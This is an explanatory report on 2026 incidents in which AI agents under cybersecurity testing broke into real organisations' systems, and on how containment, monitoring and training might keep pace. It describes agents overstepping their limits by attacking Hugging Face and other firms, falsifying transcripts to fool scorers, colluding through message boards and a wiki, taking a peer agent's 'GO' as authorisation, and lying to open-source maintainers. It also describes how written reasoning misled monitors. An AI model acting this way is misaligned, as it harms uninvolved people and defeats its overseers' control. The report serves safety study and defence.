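The same belief explains why agents altered their transcripts. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a false record of at least one command. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Many agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their records, apparently without success.

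In METR's catalogue of 44 earlier incidents, no agent had effectively erased the evidence from its logs. Falsifying new entries is less serious than erasing evidence, but it still makes a transcript less reliable as a record of what an agent did. OpenAI's agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face. In one, an agent described a malicious change to the company's code as temporary diagnostics.

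### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. One looked at what the others were doing to Hugging Face and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Others objected only to particular tactics. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a private dataset, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. The agent that proposed the email then dropped the idea.

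Few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to report because no user was present. A clearly marked reporting channel would have been easy to add, though there is no evidence that the agents would have used it.

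Refusals by individual agents gave Hugging Face little protection. An agent that left the board withdrew its own work, but the credentials and methods it had declined to use remained available there to the next agent.

### OpenAI's four explanations

OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing and identified four patterns behind the agents' conduct, one of which was reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the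 research model. Baum's analysis predicts this process when a grader misses violations.

Another was persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. For any given exercise, then, the chance of coming up on the board was about 47 times higher if no model had solved it:

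(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw, which is more than the share the models had failed to solve. Models may have solved some of these targets by a different route, since OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

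OpenAI's third explanation concerns unauthorized communication. The company trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent left a note for its own use, and another agent found it and realized that other agents were present. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

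Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although no human had approved anything.

The evidence is strongest for the unsolved tasks, because they made up a much larger share of the discussion than of the test. OpenAI found that reward hacking and unauthorized communication increased during training, which makes a link to the attacks plausible. It has not reported retraining the model without one of these pressures to see whether the attacks stop. The causes also reinforced each other. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have had no reason to look for help, and without the board it would have found no others whose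 goals it could adopt.

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI's products have protections that these tests lacked, including standing instructions to stay within bounds, software that manages the model's actions, and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

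Preliminary experiments found that the rate can drop a hundredfold, but it may drop less under other conditions. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to put stolen credentials where all the others could find them. But fewer agents would have been looking for a way in, and the board might never have become busy enough to be useful.

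OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and called in the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the actual alert. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. It also assumes that the agents would not have interfered with the monitors, although OpenAI itself warns that models may try to attack the controls around them.

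On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and learned about the message board, but the run continued. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI has since set rules for when staff must stop a run, introduced pauses in training, and widened its monitoring.

OpenAI removed the classifiers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, and the classifiers would have blocked the exercises. That goal doesn't explain why monitors were missing, since a system that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff without interrupting the model would have left the scores unchanged.

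### How far the outside investigation reached

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. The inquiry did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its handling of the incident. Almost everything known about the origins of the behaviour, the missed warnings and the benefits of monitoring therefore comes from OpenAI.

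OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that, apart from cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

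The amount of data was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that their AI analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

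The message count for the board is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board. Figures about motives and refusals depend much more on the AI analysts' judgement. If those analysts were too charitable, the agents may have reasoned about deceiving people more often than the report found.

### The German wiki and other websites

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a public website as a message board. Their tasks involved looking things up online, and OpenAI intended them to read the web but not write to it, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) explains. The agents found they could edit DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

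Willison dates the agents' first posts on the wiki to May 24. A moderator began removing them in early June, but in the week from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed the deletions, they started making backup copies. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. The agents needed only an ordinary website that accepts edits from anyone to get around the rule against writing.

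Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. OpenAI already knew about the incident but had not disclosed it. It told Reuters that the case was unrelated to Hugging Face, and later argued that it resembled incidents it had already disclosed. The case does have much in common with the Hugging Face one, since in both, agents that were supposed to work alone found somewhere to write, and other agents found what they had written.

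Researchers soon reported at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The evidence for some later finds is weaker. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that many involve only a handful of posts and that volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company.

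At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Fortune reports that OpenAI argued the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it would publish a disclosure framework within weeks. Without a standard, the number of known cases depends on what companies choose to publish and what volunteers find, so it does not show how often containment fails.

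## Why did agents attack real systems when no barrier had been broken?

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organizations. The agents could get online without defeating a barrier because the test machines had an open internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the connection, and the agents had been told in their instructions that there was none.

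The partner was Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. In each exercise, the agent had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. The prompt described everything as a simulation and set no limits on where the agent could look for the text.

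Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day. The agents had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two affected organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### How three models reacted

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same real company in all four. That company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. After failing against its intended target, the model found the real company online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

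Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It first reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

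The third model, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It broke into a stranger's system, but later recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

In July, Anthropic saw a possible trend because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. Later experiments made this less encouraging. When researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If it instead tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never stop.

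### A fourth incident

In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training records, found nothing else as severe.

The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in the testing software. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organization, gained administrator control and read one person's private information. It said throughout that the machines were part of the exercise, apart from a moment of doubt.

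The research model had also lost its target, because the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. When researchers told the model in one set of replays that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents with very little effort. OpenAI's agents had likewise asked one another for help mainly with tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

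### Did the agents know the targets were real?

Anthropic's first explanation was that the agents had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. To test this, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly noted a sign that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but the history of the task seems to have biased the agent's interpretation of it.

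The researchers also restarted the agent from points in the transcript after changing what it saw. Stronger signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. Just before it committed to the malicious package, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that a machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

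A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task worked better, but its effect wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

By contrast, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to enter. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model kept going (67% of replays, compared with 69%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. An honest description of the internet connection might not have stopped Opus 4.7, because it also needed to know which systems it was allowed to attack.

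None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text found signs that it represented them as real. But these tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27%, compared with 13%).

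Mythos 5's stated belief that its activity was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see the written reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Written reasoning had made OpenAI's monitors much better at catching reward hacking, but it can also lead a monitor to accept the agent's excuses.

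### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In late July, Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this time the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' hacking classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do.

The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

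In the most serious case, the agent found an unrelated open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, according to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, then created a second identity to endorse the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It planned to wait a few minutes before posting a supportive comment from the second identity, so that the comment would look independent.

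A maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused to approve it. A member of the public who suspected the same ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

On July 28, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The attacks had begun three days earlier. Nobody had been using a purpose-built monitor to watch the runs.

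A faulty prompt led some agents to think that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

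### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while six in 141,006 is about 0.004%. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, but that ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the institute's test was or how careful Anthropic was.

The two organizations counted different things. The institute included failed attempts, such as the rejected code, whereas agents in all six of Anthropic's runs gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which it thought an agent could have obtained internet access, even if the agent never left the exercise. The institute's staff could also examine 122 runs much more closely than Anthropic could examine 141,006, and Anthropic's automated search missed an incident.

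The overall rate also depends on the mix of models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the institute's runs and misbehaved in nine of them, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35, or about 3%. Even these figures are uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

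### When a test looks like the world

Testers want realistic exercises because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in a real situation. Hacking tests also need realistic targets because an agent that can break only into toy networks poses little danger.

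Realism has a cost that isn't obvious from a single test. An agent that has met many convincing simulations has some reason to think that the next convincing place is a simulation too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how strong that reason can be:

odds that it is simulated = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if simulated / probability if real).

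Suppose an agent has been in 1,000 simulated settings for every real one, and then sees something 100 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds are still 1,000 × 1/100, or ten to one, that it is in a simulation. Better simulations make such evidence weaker. If a simulation copies the world perfectly, everything the agent sees is equally likely in both, so the odds stay at 1,000 to one.

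Anthropic suspects that something like this happened, because many of the environments in which it trains Claude are simulated. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct on the grounds that the setting was fake. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that the setting was fake, but it was dangerous for it to learn that this excused such conduct.

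An agent should stop even if the odds are ten to one that its target isn't real, because that still leaves a 9% chance of attacking a real company. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it said 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. The agent was willing to act despite a small chance of serious harm, so a better estimate alone would not have prevented the attack.

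But an agent that refuses to attack anything that might be real will also refuse a realistic exercise, so testers will learn little about its skill. They can tell it that the targets are simulated, as Anthropic's prompt did, but if that is false, the agent has a reason to dismiss every sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling agents what they should not do, such as use the internet, instead of what they supposedly cannot do. An agent can follow that kind of instruction, or a list of permitted targets, without working out what is real.

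The same conflict arose when Anthropic tried to reproduce the incidents in test scenarios where another AI simulated the outside world. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted targets. In another, an agent doing ordinary technical work could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox |
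|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models were much better at staying in their sandboxes, but in the hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 stands out, they were no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7 at avoiding severe harm. The misconduct rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the AI simulating the world was trying to provoke misconduct.

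In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The test therefore can't fully distinguish a model that would attack a real company from one that has recognized the exercise. A more realistic version would be more informative, but if developers trained future models on it, those models would get more practice at treating realistic places as fake.

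### The dispute over blame

Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. On July 30, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. On August 31, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed. On September 9, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

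In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web mostly blamed the testing arrangements. It described a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", since one partner had built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Willison took a similar view of the British case. He was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

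The testing arrangements explain how the agents reached their victims. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But a shared supplier doesn't explain why Mythos 5 also attacked strangers in the institute's test, where the connection was deliberate, or why models in the same simulated exercise behaved so differently.

Anthropic identified its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release as one likely reason for the model's poor record. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Weak early evidence suggested that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more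 training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

The operational fault and the models' faults were both necessary for these attacks, so fixing either might have prevented them. The operational fault is easier to fix, because testers can check a connection before each run. Nobody can yet check a model's judgement that way, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown a risk of misconduct this severe.

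### Was any of the other incidents a breakout?

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, also made changes inside those systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular had run this test too, and The News reports that Meta blamed the model's internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead questioned Meta, asking among other things how the company authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

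Meta's model reached the internet by an open path, as Anthropic's agents had. Mythos 5 is the least clear case, because it got online with credentials it had found during the exercise. But those credentials led to machines it was supposed to use, and those machines should not have had an internet connection. All these agents defeated their victims' defences without having to defeat the barrier that was supposed to contain them.

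The British incident was misuse of a connection the institute had granted. One agent got around some of GitHub's network restrictions, but none tried to break out of the institute's sandbox.

News reports such as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* described another case as an escape. Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. A misconfiguration had left the sandbox's internet access open (The Next Web, 2026), and the model used it to find and read the test answers. It attacked nobody, so this was reward hacking through an open connection. Callahan reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI, whose software the sandbox used, blamed Frontier's configuration.

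In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases from its tests and internal work, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls their impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had obtained data that a website kept behind a fee or an access token. In both kinds of case it got past somebody else's barrier, as the agents in the hacking tests had.

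Claude also submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later.

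The task required the model to use live webpages, so this was misuse of permitted access. The case also shows that agents can confuse practice with reality outside hacking. An invented tip would have been harmless on a copy of the site, but detectives might have spent time on this one. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

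The remaining cases come closest to a breakout. Claude found a way around limits in the tool it uses to fetch webpages, and those limits were working. This was a minor breakout if Anthropic had meant them to control where Claude could go. If they were only technical limits of the tool, Claude had not defeated a barrier.

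## Can restrictions keep pace with more capable agents?

After the incidents of 2026, developers closed the gaps their agents had used and put stronger barriers around their next models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, doubts that such repairs will keep working. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle."

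### Cotra's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The barriers contain flaws that nobody has found.
2. Each generation of agents is better at finding such flaws than the one before.
3. Agents with the same motives as those that attacked Hugging Face will search for them.

If all of these are true, some agent will eventually get past its restrictions, and fixing one flaw only delays that until an agent finds another. Cotra expects agents to be much more capable within six months, so the delay may be short.

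OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had tested, which supports the argument. The agents also kept studying the scorer after they had the answers. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

The conclusion also requires that agents find flaws faster than operators can remove them. Operators can repair a flaw or remove the software that contains it. They can also try to change the agents' goals, and Cotra claims only that hardening the barrier won't be enough by itself.

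### Fewer services to attack

A flaw in a service matters only if the agent can reach that service. Since July, OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them. In October it said that its most advanced models, called frontier models, would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

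Suppose an agent can reach ten services, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With only two services, it is just under 10%. A later agent would need to be able to exploit about 23% of services, instead of 5%, before the risk from those two reached 40%. Removing services can therefore offset a large increase in skill, and a small interface is also easier to verify with the machine-checked proofs described earlier.

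An operator can't repeat this improvement forever, because the agent still needs a way to receive its task and return the result. Some of the remaining services are also so basic that staff may not think of them as exposed. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot because OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The misconfiguration had left a path open, although news reports called the incident an escape.

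Cutting off services also stops being practical once people want to use the model for ordinary work. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model at work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws before the agents do. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defense against other models. It already has its strongest models attack their own containment by trying to reach the internet, leave the sandbox or contact other isolated agents, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) explains.

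Defenders have some advantages. They can read the source code and settings of their own systems, look for flaws before a training run begins, and delay the run if they find any. A repair also protects against every later agent, and an agent that finds a flaw may lose the use of it as soon as somebody notices.

Defenders also benefit when both sides use the same model, because their search will probably find the flaws that the model finds easily. The flaws that remain are mostly ones the same model would struggle to find. But this works only if the defenders make enough attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, 10,000 attempts will miss it 37% of the time, and 50,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so a defensive search with a few hundred would have missed many flaws that those agents could find.

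A model in training is harder to contain because it may become more capable than any model the defenders had when they tested the barrier. OpenAI can narrow this gap by testing with newer versions as training continues, but each new version has to be inside the barrier before anyone can use it to test that barrier.

The searches have found weaknesses. A tester quoted by Bruce Schneier in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* says that ordinary virtual machines do not reliably hold agents with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened ones. OpenAI's test agents also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a test than after an attack, but they also confirm Cotra's premise that strengthened barriers still have undiscovered flaws. OpenAI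 concedes that even several layers of isolation are not guaranteed to stop a more capable model.

Finding a flaw helps only if someone then fixes it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it didn't patch an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. AI may speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them, but a company still has to test each change and interrupt its work to install it.

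The searching model may also be untrustworthy. If it has the same motives as the agents it is meant to help contain, it could leave a flaw out of its report. Planting known flaws and checking whether the model reports them would catch some dishonesty, unless the model recognized the planted ones.

### Removing the motive

An agent that accepts that a task is impossible and stops has no reason to search for flaws, however skilled it is. Cotra wants developers to concentrate on removing models' motivation to cheat on tests, and she calls for a new science of training, with minimum standards, to achieve this.

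OpenAI has begun improving its graders to catch more unsafe behaviour and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. It is also trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. These changes address the reward hacking that OpenAI considers one cause of the July attack, but the company reported no results in its August announcement.

Anthropic's tests offer some evidence that newer models can have different dispositions without being less capable. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in a test where Mythos 5 often did. It still took severely harmful actions in many runs of the hacking exercise, so an agent may learn to stay in its own sandbox and still attack other people's systems.

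OpenAI wrote in November that research had not yet reached the point where it could rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Training also can't remove every motive to cause harm, because some come from other people. A user can ask the agent to carry out an attack, and a stranger can hide instructions in a document it reads. So training has to make the agent resist those people as well as its own temptation to cheat.

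### One breach in 100,000 runs

Imperfect training and imperfect barriers may seem good enough when failures are rare. Suppose an agent gets through its barrier in one of every 100,000 runs. A laboratory that does 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of any breach. A laboratory that does a million should expect ten on average, and its chance of having none is

(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−10</sup>,

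or about one in 22,000.

A million runs is not unusual, since Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. For a 99% chance of no breach in a million runs, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million, or 1,000 times lower than in the example.

It is very hard to show by testing that a barrier is this reliable. If a barrier survives *n* independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about three in a million. It would take about 300 million clean tests to support a rate below one in 100 million, and the result would apply only to agents like those tested, so the next model would need new tests.

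The failure rate has two parts, the chance that an agent tries to get out and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. With *n* runs, a fraction *m* in which the agent tries, and a fraction *s* of those attempts that succeed, the expected number of breaches is

*n* × *m* × *s*.

If one agent in 1,000 attempts a breach and one attempt in 100 succeeds, a million runs produce ten breaches. If the next model is five times as good at finding flaws and the laboratory runs it three times as often, the number rises to 150, provided nothing else changes. To get back to ten, the laboratory would have to cut either the attempt rate or the success rate by a factor of 15, or reduce both, for example by making attempts a third as common and a fifth as likely to succeed.

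Cotra argues that *s* tends to rise with every generation of agents. Removing services and repairing flaws lower *s*, and better training lowers *m*. Restrictions keep pace only if these efforts together outweigh the growth in both skill and use.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents shared methods and stolen credentials. If breaches always came in groups of ten, a million runs would produce one group on average, and the chance of having no breaches would be 37% instead of one in 22,000. The laboratory would have fewer incidents, but each would involve more agents and could do more damage. The formula also leaves out harm, so a question sent to a chatbot counts as much as the theft of a company's credentials.

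### When a second barrier helps

A laboratory can greatly reduce *s* by putting one barrier behind another. If each of two barriers fails in one run in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one run in a million. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog therefore proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" against misaligned systems.

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one barrier makes the failure of the other no more likely. In general, the chance that both fail is

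*P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Suppose both barriers depend on the same password, and an agent finds it in one run in 10,000. The second barrier adds no protection in those runs. A million runs would lead to roughly 100 breaches from this cause alone, compared with the one expected if the barriers were independent.

Barriers can also fail together without sharing any parts. Imagine that 1% of agents are expert hackers who defeat any given barrier one time in ten, while the other 99% never defeat one. Tested separately, each barrier fails in one run in 1,000. Both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of runs, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate for independent barriers, because every agent that gets past the first barrier is an expert. A laboratory that tested each barrier on this mix of agents and multiplied the failure rates would be far too confident.

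OpenAI now surrounds its research models with three layers: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and controls on the network and cloud that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. After the September incident, it added blocks in two independent layers. Such layers are less likely to share a flaw than two copies of the same sandbox, but the same staff may configure them all, and one powerful account may be able to change them all. In July, agents that took over a research cluster found credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring there.

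Alignment and isolation should fail more independently than two kinds of isolation would, because an error in a network setting doesn't change an agent's aims. They still share some weaknesses. Training that rewards an agent for getting around obstacles makes it more willing to test barriers and better at defeating them. A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning can also accept the agent's excuses, as happened with Mythos 5.

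### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each kind of work separately. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

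OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, staff had let a run continue after a security alert.

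A real incident tested these arrangements on September 20. The monitor noticed the agent's contact with the chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

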